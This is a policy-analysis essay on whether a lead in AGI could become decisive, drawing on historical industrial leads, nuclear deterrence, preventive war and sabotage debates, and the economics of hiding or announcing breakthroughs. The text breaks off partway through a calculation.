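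The gap between American and Chinese laboratories may be widening. SCSP cites scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3, which came out in July. A Chinese laboratory would have had to gain 11 points in about four months to remain five points behind Fable 5.2, whereas the frontier usually rises by about 14 points a year. Two of the strongest Chinese contenders were running late. However, chip shortages and safeguards against distillation could explain a widening gap without any contribution from automated research.

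Scores for models on general sale can also understate a leader's advantage. Anthropic initially gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, because it feared that others would use it for cyberattacks. In CAISI's evaluation, Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was therefore about 20 points behind the American models that anyone could buy, but 36 points behind the one that Anthropic had held back.

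## What happened to earlier industrial leads?

AI companies in 2026 lead their closest followers by months, but earlier industrial leads lasted for decades. Britain was ahead in mechanised manufacturing for most of a century. German firms dominated synthetic dyes for about 40 years, and American firms led in semiconductors for almost as long before Japan overtook them. Britain banned the export of its machines and German companies relied on patents, but the American company that invented the transistor taught others how to make it.

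### British machinery

Britain made about 2% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and almost 23% by 1880, according to estimates in Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*.

| Share of world manufacturing | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
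| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| South Asia | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Britain's share of total world output was much smaller, because farming still made up much of the world economy. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it at roughly 5% in 1820, 9% in 1870 and 8% in 1913.

Parliament began trying to keep industrial skills at home before most of this rise. A 1719 law forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries and penalised anyone who tried to entice them. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, the best way to steal an innovation was to bribe a skilled workman, because few reliable textbooks or journals explained how things worked. Later laws banned the export of tools and machines, especially those for making textiles.

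France kept recruiting British workers anyway. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes the career of John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who spent several decades obtaining tools for the French government and persuading English workmen to move to France. The best-known example in America is Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill. He sailed in 1789 without drawings or models, and by the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. Richard Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in Derbyshire in 1771, so the Americans were about two decades behind.

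The historian David Jeremy studied the Board of Trade's records to find out how well the bans worked. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite officials' ingenuity. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about his research, adds that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. The countries that received the workers had no reason to help Britain. Jeremy quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with his cutlery tools by 1817. When customs officers there asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he quoted a satirical poem that excused perjury, and they laughed and wrote it down.

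Many British industrialists also opposed the bans, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. The bans kept them out of foreign markets and encouraged other countries to develop their own machines. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 but kept controls on many machines until 1843. In between, an engineer could legally move to France and build a machine that he couldn't legally ship there.

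The bans may still have slowed some followers, though they were only one of several obstacles. Entrepreneurs around Philadelphia adopted only parts of the new textile technology. Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* attributes their choices to market forces and technical limits, as well as to efforts to help or hinder them.

Britain's share of world manufacturing was higher in 1880 than in 1860, so its lead didn't depend on the bans. The lead ended because other countries, above all the United States, grew faster. Britain manufactured 2.8 times as much as the United States in 1860 and 1.6 times as much in 1880, but by 1900 the United States manufactured about 28% more than Britain. According to a British minister's estimates in Hansard (1976), the record of Parliament, Britain's share of world industrial production fell from 9.5% in 1950 to 4% in 1974.

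Most of the world caught up much later than the United States and Germany did. China and South Asia together made 57% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 8% in 1900. *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007* (Bénétrix) finds that less industrialised countries as a group didn't start to catch up until about 1920. The British case therefore gives some support to both views of leads, because Britain's lead over its closest rivals faded within a few decades of its peak, while the gap between the industrial countries and everyone else widened for more than a century.

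### German dyes

The pioneer in synthetic dyes, William Perkin, was also British. He discovered a purple dye in London in 1856 and started a company to make it. German firms soon overtook their British competitors, and by 1914 made more than three-quarters of the world's synthetic dyes. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) reports that German firms also received 70% of all American patents for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910.

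German firms' patents kept competitors from using the inventions in them, and the firms protected themselves further by leaving out details. The chemical company BASF withheld critical information about the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air. American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process.

Because of the First World War, German firms lost access to their foreign customers and then lost their American patents. In October 1917, the Trading with the Enemy Act let American firms use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort. A week before the fighting ended, Congress confiscated all enemy-owned patents. The government took more than 4,500 chemical patents, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 of them to American firms.

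Moser and Voena used this episode to measure how much access to a leader's inventions helps a follower. They divided chemistry into 7,248 narrow fields and compared the 336 in which American firms had received at least one licence with the rest. Tariffs and better scientific training affected all the fields, so a larger increase in patenting in the licensed fields would probably come from the licences. They found that licensing increased patenting by American inventors by about 20%. French inventors, who couldn't use the licences, showed no such increase.

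The full effect of licensing confiscated German patents took eight or nine years to appear. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from the patents and failed. Companies apparently had to learn by making the products themselves. At the chemical company Du Pont, the firm's own licences increased its patenting about four times as much as licences held by others did.

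German firms kept inventing after they lost the patents. They returned to the American market in the 1920s and resumed patenting there. In *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015) found that American licensing was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany, perhaps because German firms faced stronger competitors.

Germany's dominance in dyes had lasted about 40 years and showed little sign of fading before the war. American firms got an opening only because of the war and the confiscation of thousands of patents, and they still needed most of a decade to make full use of it. The case therefore supports the view that leads last more than Germany's eventual loss suggests.

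### American semiconductors

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. Transistors switch and amplify electric current, and a modern chip contains billions of them. From 1952, AT&T sold licences on standard terms for an advance payment of $25,000 against future royalties, although it could have tried to keep the technology to itself. More than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how to make transistors.

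*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes two motives for this generosity. The government had sued in 1949 to break up AT&T, and high licence fees would have drawn attention to the company's market power. AT&T's engineers also hoped that other companies would improve the transistor in ways AT&T could use.

The number of patents that built on the transistor jumped after licensing began. Inventors at companies that had attended the courses increased their patenting most relative to their usual rate, but inventors who had not attended accounted for most of the total increase. AT&T's 1953 royalty cut, from 5% of the transistor's price to 2%, made no further difference. Permission to use the technology and help with it seem to have mattered more than the exact royalty rate.

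The lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone and stay out of every business except telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) compared these patents with similar ones owned by other companies. Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited AT&T's about 17% more often than they otherwise would have. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6% among large, old companies.

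Watzinger and colleagues point out that transistor patents don't account for this result. AT&T had been licensing them for four years by then. But the lawsuit and the licensing it encouraged probably helped create the independent chip industry. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore considered the suit one of the industry's most important events.

The decree did not increase innovation in telephone equipment, the market it was supposed to open. AT&T's local telephone companies kept buying from AT&T's own factories and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones. Rivals had free access to the technology but hardly anyone to sell to. An AI company whose model came preinstalled in most offices might similarly keep its customers after competitors matched the model.

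Japanese firms were among those that benefited from AT&T's openness. Sony, then a struggling young company, bought a transistor licence in 1953 and later sold more than 1.5 million of its pocket radios. By the late 1970s, larger Japanese firms were competing in memory chips. In 1986 Japan overtook the United States in world chip sales, and by the end of the decade it had about half the market.

The US government responded mainly through trade policy. Under a 1986 agreement, Japanese companies had to charge at least a minimum price for memory chips, and Japan was supposed to open its market to foreign suppliers. When the US government decided that Japan was not complying, it put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. In 1987 American chipmakers also set up a joint research organisation, Sematech, which received public money.

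American firms regained first place in the early 1990s, but it isn't clear how much these measures helped. The minimum prices raised costs for American computer makers and helped South Korea's Samsung expand. Much of the American recovery came from microprocessors, where Japan had never been strong.

Sytsma lists American semiconductors alongside British machinery as a lead that eroded. After about four decades in front, American firms did lose the lead in memory chips, and much manufacturing moved to East Asia. But they still account for about half of the world's chip sales, largely because they then took the lead in designing the most valuable kinds.

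### Inventing a technology or spreading it

Japan led in chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the American economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains this by arguing that a country rises mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology throughout its economy, and that inventing it first matters less. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and has uses in most industries. Ding calls its spread "diffusion", but he means spread within a country, which is closer to deployment.

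Ding contrasts his theory with the usual view that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries. In an interview with The Wire China, he says cheap iron was the key technology in Britain's rise because it made early mechanisation possible. Britain also had many practical engineers, some taught through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, and its productivity surged. A century later, Japan dominated several electronics industries while American companies put computers to wider use, including in services.

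In each case, Ding mostly credits education and training that produced large numbers of ordinary engineers rather than a few brilliant scientists. He also tests the theory statistically across a larger group of countries, comparing their training in software engineering with how widely they adopted computers. He concludes that the United States is better placed than China to train the people it needs for AI, and he thinks American policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China.

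The most serious criticism is that the theory works better in hindsight. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can act on the theory without knowing in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly argue that the book doesn't specify which kinds of training institution work, so it risks calling a country's institutions effective simply because the technology spread there.

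Ding replies that researchers can sometimes identify a general-purpose technology early, such as by counting how many different kinds of patent mention it. He accepts that he doesn't specify the best institutions, which have changed from one industrial revolution to the next. Drezner's objection is weaker for AGI, because a system that can do almost all cognitive work would by definition have uses in every industry.

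AGI raises a different problem for Ding's theory. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers, and Ding doesn't address this in his reply. He thinks countries succeed by training engineers who can apply a new technology. If AGI could do the engineers' work, a country with few engineers could rent as much AI labor as it needed. How widely it used AI would then depend more on its chips and electricity, and on whether its laws and managers allowed the change.

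David Kang also objects that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had far fewer people. China has about four times the American population, so it could match American output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that Japan's total output reached 71% of the American level in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China now, and that power depends on efficiency as well as size.

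Kang's point is stronger for shares of world production, which depend on a country's total output. It also helps explain why the United States overtook Britain instead of just catching up. In Sytsma's model, a fading lead only shrinks towards parity, whereas a larger follower can overtake the leader after copying its technology.

### What would be different about AGI?

Followers in these earlier industries needed people with the skills to use the leader's technology. The Americans needed Slater to build their spinning machines, and American chemists needed years of practice before they could make use of German patents. AGI could do the research and engineering itself, so a leader could develop its next technology while its rivals were still training people to copy the last one.

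Chips are a partial precedent for AI that helps to build better AI. Engineers have used computers to design new chips for decades, so better chips helped to produce their own successors, and Japan still caught up with the United States. But those computers only helped the engineers, and progress still depended on how fast the engineers could work. A system that could replace them might give its owner a much larger advantage, at least until rivals had a similar system.

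Copying an AI system also costs very little compared with training a person. Britain needed years to train each mechanic, who could work in only one place at a time. A company with AGI could start another million copies as soon as it had the chips, so it could supply foreign customers on a scale no earlier leader could match before local competitors had learned the business.

An AI company could sell access to its system over the internet without handing over the system itself. Britain tried something similar when it exported cloth but banned the export of the machines that made it. The AI company may find its technology easier to guard, since a file on a secure server is easier to watch than thousands of mechanics and every ship in port. But its competitors can learn more from what it sells, because developers can train a model on another model's answers, whereas nobody could learn to build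 a loom by studying cloth.

Easy copying would also make a theft more damaging. The German patents that American firms obtained only described inventions, often incompletely, and the firms needed eight or nine years to benefit fully. A rival that obtained the weights of an AGI would have a working system as soon as it could run them. It might not know how to train a better one, but it could use the stolen system to work on that problem.

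Ideas would probably keep leaking as long as people developed the systems, because AI researchers can change employers, as Bell Labs' researchers did. Gordon Teal left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments, which became one of the largest chip companies, and William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left to start a company in California. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to replace AI researchers eventually.

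Customers would also still have reason to want more than one supplier. When IBM chose Intel's processor for its personal computer, it didn't want to depend on a single company, so in 1982 Intel agreed to let its competitor AMD make the processors too. A bank or foreign government that relied on one company's AGI for most of its work would be far more exposed than IBM was. Such a customer might pay to keep a weaker supplier in business, which would give that supplier money and experience it could use to catch up. But if the leader's system were improving very quickly, using the weaker one could become too expensive.

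Three cases can't show how often leads fade, particularly since writers tend to choose famous leads that ended. They are better evidence of how long a follower takes to catch up when it has to train people and build factories. AGI would probably shorten the training for any follower with a good system of its own, but the follower would still have to build the factories.

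## How does an economic lead differ from a military one?

An industrial lead can come with military power or without it. Britain had the world's strongest navy while it led in manufacturing, but Japan relied on American forces for its defence when it overtook the United States in chip sales. A country that was ahead in AGI might pursue either kind of lead, and its rivals might not care which one it intended.

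### How AI could give a military advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a project's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how far ahead it is and how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that step takes a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader will finish long before the runner-up begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably advance together. Bostrom lists economic productivity among the abilities that could turn such a lead into power, along with hacking, strategic planning and technological research.

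In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop better missile defences, new kinds of drone and highly destructive cyberweapons. They think the state's ability to keep inventing and fielding weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any single weapon.

Better AI might not help in every kind of fighting, though. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) divide warfare with AI into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. If cheap autonomous drones favoured quantity, for example, a country with more factories might beat one with better AI.

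### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

Russia and China can threaten American cities with nuclear weapons however good American drones become. To dominate a nuclear power, a country with the lead in AI would have to prevent it from retaliating. It could try to destroy the rival's weapons, cut the communications that control them, or shoot down any remaining missiles. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the security researcher Sam Winter-Levy and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani discuss how AI might help and how the rival might respond.

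| Target | How AI might help the attacker | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combining sonar, magnetic and satellite data to pick out faint traces | A vast and noisy ocean, jamming, decoys that play recordings of submarines |
| Missiles on trucks | Sorting images faster than analysts can, which shrinks the search area | Netting over roads, dummy launchers, faster trucks |
| Command networks | Hacking, and tracking mobile command posts | Bunkers 700 metres underground, backup networks, standing orders |
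| Missiles in flight | Telling warheads from decoys, designing better interceptors | Large salvos, cheap decoys, delivery by torpedo or smuggling |

The attacker would have to succeed against almost all of these targets at once. Suppose a rival had ten submarines at sea and AI gave the attacker a 95% chance of finding each one. If the searches were independent, the chance of finding all ten would be about 60%. At 99% each, it would be about 90%. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker couldn't test its plan on the real targets, because a rehearsal might look like the start of an attack.

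Many of the defender's options are also cheap and don't require equally good AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon similarly concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may even help the side that is hiding, by making military deception more effective.

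Nuclear powers are unlikely to leave their arsenals unchanged in any case. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their arsenals to close gaps they see in their deterrents.

### Why it might fail

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that deterrence has survived because overcoming it costs too much, and that AI could change that cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the side building missiles can always stay ahead. If AI engineers cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the side building interceptors would win.

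Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The leading country could then afford radar and laser satellites to search for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. If a first strike would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, leaders might be more willing to order one.

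The savings are the weakest part of this argument. Pimpale's example requires a hundredfold cut in cost, whereas a tenfold cut would only bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so eliminating both would make a rocket two or three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and parts. Some parts could become much cheaper. For example, a device that satellites use to work out which way they are facing can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

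The speed of AI progress is a more serious threat to deterrence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that dangerous periods could arise if AI improved faster than nuclear states could adapt. Rivals would notice a leader filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice software that suddenly made better sense of data the leader already had. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the most pessimistic view, that nuclear weapons would protect a country without comparable AI only temporarily.

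A leader might also attack without being certain of destroying all of the enemy's weapons. Many academics think such an attack would be pointless, since even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. AI could therefore weaken deterrence before it made a perfect first strike possible.

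Deterrence would probably survive a lead of a few months, because most of what Pimpale describes would take years to build. The United States, for example, doesn't plan to launch the first satellite in its new radar constellation until 2028. A leader would need enough time and money to finish such projects before its rivals responded, and an economic lead could supply the money.

### What an economic lead can buy

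Davidson's essay for Forethought describes how a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without aggression or breaking international norms. No treaty forbids a country from growing faster than its neighbours. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop that growth.

A country that grew rich in this way could buy a lot of influence. If it were a hundred times as rich as a neighbour, it could double the neighbour's income by giving away 1% of its own. It could also withhold supplies. Leicht writes in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the US government has already used its export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to Claude Fable 5. Leicht expects countries without advanced AI of their own to have little bargaining power, even if their citizens live better than they do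 now.

Control over access to a large market can also help a country set standards. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would have reason to comply because they could otherwise lose access to lucrative markets. A country that bought most of the world's goods could make similar demands on its own.

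The most direct way to turn wealth into force is to spend it on arms. If two countries spend the same share of their income on arms, and one has ten times the income, it spends ten times as much. To match it, the poorer country has to spend a share ten times as large.

| Leader's share of income spent on arms | Share the follower needs with a tenfold income gap | Share the follower needs with a hundredfold gap |
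|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 3% | 30% | 300% |
| 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

If the leader's income were ten times the follower's, a determined follower could match the leader when it spent 1% of its income, but matching 3% would probably require something like a wartime economy. If the leader's income were a hundred times larger, it could spend more than the follower's entire income by using little more than 1% of its own.

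Higher spending would take time to produce a much larger arsenal. Suppose two countries start with equal arsenals, each worth ten years of the follower's military spending, and the leader then begins to spend ten times as much as the follower. If nothing wore out or became obsolete, the leader's arsenal would be about 1.8 times the size of the follower's after one year and four times its size after five. Weapons designed by much better AI could make the old stock obsolete and shorten this delay.

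### What it cannot buy by itself

A follower can deter a leader that outspends it if it has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's income, according to 80,000 Hours. Yet the United States has had little success forcing either country to give way on the issues it cares about most.

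A rich country can lose a war even to an opponent without nuclear weapons. The United States was far richer and better armed than North Vietnam or the Taliban, and it lost both wars. American voters would accept only so many casualties for limited aims. Robot soldiers might ease that constraint, but they would still have to control a population that didn't want them there.

These cases show that wealth doesn't automatically bring control, but they may be poor guides to an economy that can build weapons without human labour. If an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile, a country with ten times its rival's military budget can afford one interceptor for every missile. With a hundred times the budget, it could afford ten per missile, even if AI had not made interceptors cheaper. Decoys would raise the cost of defence. Even a defence that stopped 95% of 200 warheads would let ten through.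 A country with a large enough economic lead could pay for a serious attempt to overcome deterrence, but the attempt might fail.

Sytsma declines to predict whether a decisive economic advantage would lead to political or military dominance, because the outcome would depend on institutions, deterrence and leaders' choices. That limit is sensible for a model of income and hardware, but it means we can't infer from even a hundredfold income gap in the RAND simulations whether the richer country could make the poorer one obey.

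Military power can also bring wealth. A dominant state could forbid its rivals to build chip factories, or take their technology, as the United States took German chemical patents during the First World War. But countries can have military power without an economic lead. The Soviet Union competed with the much richer United States in nuclear weapons for decades by spending a far larger share of its income on arms. A country that used its AI mainly for weapons could become militarily strong while falling behind economically, because the chips and engineers it used for weapons couldn't help its economy grow.

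### Why rivals may not wait

A country that expects to become much weaker has a reason to act while it still can. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* bases this argument on a 1995 paper by Fearon. Wars destroy things both sides want, so a negotiated deal should usually leave both better off. But the weakening country can't rely on a deal if the other side will soon be strong enough to break it.

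For example, suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If the follower has an even chance of winning today, it can expect to gain 40 by fighting. If AGI will soon cut its chance of winning to one in ten, the leader could later expect 80 from a war and would have no reason to leave the follower more than 20. Nothing would force the leader to keep a promise made now to give the follower 40, so the follower does better by fighting at once.

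Nuclear weapons weaken this reasoning. If a war would do 60 worth of damage to each side, the follower would expect a net loss of 10 from fighting today, so it would do better to wait. This may be why *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers a preventive war over AGI unlikely. It also argues that a country is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another country from gaining one. A leader that was losing its advantage might therefore be more likely to attack than a follower.

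Sabotage could delay a rival without a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They think the threat could keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does, and call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Attacks could begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and the bombing of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such attacks are feasible because advanced AI depends on huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with lax security.

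States have sabotaged rivals' nuclear programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Germany's programme in the Second World War and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, which suggests that sabotage may only delay a determined country.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and partly out of sight, so a rival might not know when to act. It might also fear retaliation, since the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. If China thought that bombing a data centre could start a nuclear war, it might prefer to risk American dominance. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, likewise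 doubts in *Refining MAIM* that rivals could set clear limits or make credible threats.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that one fairly clear limit is that a rival should not let a huge fleet of AI systems design its successors without human involvement. They expect such a fleet to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt the process. They add that threats can work without exact limits. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, even though the United States has never said precisely what would provoke nuclear retaliation.

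Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise another objection. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a rival down, because the rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres.

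The objection also applies less to a country that earns its income from selling AI. It could stop automating research and still sell the AI it had, but it would lose that income if a rival destroyed its data centres. A country running a secret military project would have less to lose, so the threat of an attack might deter a commercial leader more effectively.

Better defences could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Mazarr therefore proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller suggest that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's new weapons,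 whichever country reaches AGI first.

The critics give good reasons to doubt that sabotage would provide a stable peace, but weaker reasons to think that nobody would try it. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI. A government could attack because it wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

### An alternative or a matter of timing?

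A country could want only prosperity and still look like a threat, because the AI that designs its robots could also design interceptors, and a factory that makes delivery drones could make armed ones. Other countries would have to judge what that country could do in five years as well as what it intended now.

The fastest route to an economic lead, an intelligence explosion, depends on automated AI research, which is also the activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. A rival that feared such research would have the same reason to sabotage it whether the leader hoped to sell software or build weapons. The rival would also have reason to act early, since Sytsma found that early countermeasures against an explosion worked better than later ones.

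Rivals are less likely to attack a country that pulls ahead gradually. The United States responded to China's decades of rapid growth with tariffs and export controls, but did not attack. If AI made a country two or three times as rich as its rivals over 20 years, the rivals would have time to copy its technology and strengthen their deterrents. That country could then lead economically without dominating militarily, as Japan did in chips.

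An economic lead of tenfold or more would differ from a military one mostly in timing. The leader could afford overwhelming conventional forces within a few years, and it could keep trying to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons for as long as it stayed rich. Whether it succeeded would depend on how well it could find those weapons and how well its rivals could hide them, which more money could influence but not guarantee. If it wanted its rivals to believe that it had only economic aims, it could leave their deterrents alone, for instance by agreeing not to build the satellites and interceptors that would threaten them.

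## Why would a company hide a breakthrough, and why would it announce one?

A company that expects rivals to copy or sabotage a breakthrough has a reason to keep quiet about it. But it also has to attract investors, recruit researchers and pay for computing, all of which are harder if nobody knows what it has achieved. AI companies usually compromise by disclosing some things and hiding others.

### Why ideas are hard to sell

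Suppose an engineer discovers how to train AI models at a tenth of the usual cost and offers the method to a laboratory for $1 billion. The laboratory will want to know how the method works before it pays, but once the engineer has explained it, the laboratory no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this a fundamental paradox in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

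A buyer who does pay can still ruin the seller's business by passing the idea on at almost no cost. Arrow concluded that without legal protection, inventors can keep a monopoly on an idea only by using it themselves. But they may exploit it less well than others could, any productive use reveals part of it, and employees take their knowledge with them when they change jobs.

AI companies can partly avoid this paradox. A customer can try a model over the internet and pay for its answers without learning how the company trained it, though distillation lets some customers copy the model's abilities. General AI might also make secret use more profitable than Arrow expected. The inventor of a new alloy who knows nothing about cars has to make a deal with a carmaker. A company with general AI could have the system learn the car business, although it would still need a factory.

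Patents are meant to let inventors reveal an idea and still own it, but many companies prefer secrecy. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories. Managers estimated how often each form of protection had worked for their recent innovations. For new products, secrecy and a head start over competitors each worked a little more than half the time, and patents came last among the main methods. For new production processes, secrecy was clearly the most effective. Asked why they had not patented an invention, 24% of managers said the main reason was the information a patent would disclose.

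A method for training AI resembles a production process because customers see only the finished model, so the survey suggests that secrecy should protect the method well. But the survey recorded the opinions of managers at manufacturing firms three decades ago, and such opinions can change quickly. In a similar survey in 1983, secrecy was not among the top two ways to protect new products in any of 33 industries. By 1994 it was among the top two in 24 of them, and Cohen and colleagues could not explain the change.

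Secrecy also does not stop a rival from making the same discovery independently, as *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) points out. This is a serious weakness in AI, where several laboratories often pursue the same idea. DeepSeek published the training algorithm behind R1 before OpenAI announced o1, so OpenAI could not have kept that algorithm from DeepSeek.

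### Profiting from knowing first

A company can also make money from a breakthrough by betting on its consequences. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gives the example of Eli Whitney in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Whitney patented a machine for cleaning cotton in 1794 and spent years failing to stop others from copying it. Because he knew before anyone else that cotton was about to become much cheaper to process, he could have bought land suitable for growing it, or invested in the warehouses and shipping firms that would handle the extra trade.

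In one of Hirshleifer's numerical examples, a trader secretly learns which of two outcomes will occur. He spends his entire wealth of 200 on claims that pay out only in that outcome, at a price of 0.3 each. When the news becomes public, the price rises to 0.5, which raises his wealth to 333. The trader wants to keep the secret only until he has finished buying, and then he wants everyone to hear it, because he makes no profit until the price rises.

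An AI company could do something similar with chips and electricity. If it knew its new system would greatly increase demand for computing, it could sign long contracts for data centres at the old price before announcing the system.

Hirshleifer doubted that inventors could always profit much in this way. They can bet only as much money as they have, and they would struggle to find partners without giving the secret away. Other events might also move the price against them. The large AI companies have more money to bet than Whitney did, but everyone already knows they want more computing power, so suppliers have probably raised their prices already. That leaves less to gain from a secret.

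### Why a company might share its research

In 2017, when researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their latest AI work, Bostrom explained why this openness could be in a company's own interest. Researchers, especially talented young ones, want to build a reputation, so a company that lets them publish can recruit better people. Original research also keeps a company's staff skilled enough to understand and use other people's discoveries, so it can be worth doing even if the company cannot keep the results to itself. And because copying takes time, a company that publishes an idea still has a short head start.

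A company may also own something that its breakthrough makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore. Even if competitors copy the technique, the company can mine its own previously worthless deposits. Alibaba is in a similar position when it releases open-weight models, because it sells the cloud computing that people need to run them.

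Recruitment seems to be a weaker reason for openness than it was in 2017. OpenAI and Anthropic keep much of their best work private and still attract leading researchers, perhaps because they offer high pay and access to the strongest models. Owning a related business is still a good reason to be open, but it applies less to a company whose main product is the model. This may help explain why the leaders keep their weights private while their followers release them, since a follower that earns little from its models has less to lose.

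### When does hiding pay?

Suppose a company has built a system that no rival can match. Using it internally is worth V million dollars a month. Selling access would add $500 million a month, but rivals would learn from the released system, so the company's lead would last 6 months instead of 12. If the extra profits stop when the lead ends, the two choices are worth

**Hidden: 12 × V**

**Released: 6 × (V + 500)**

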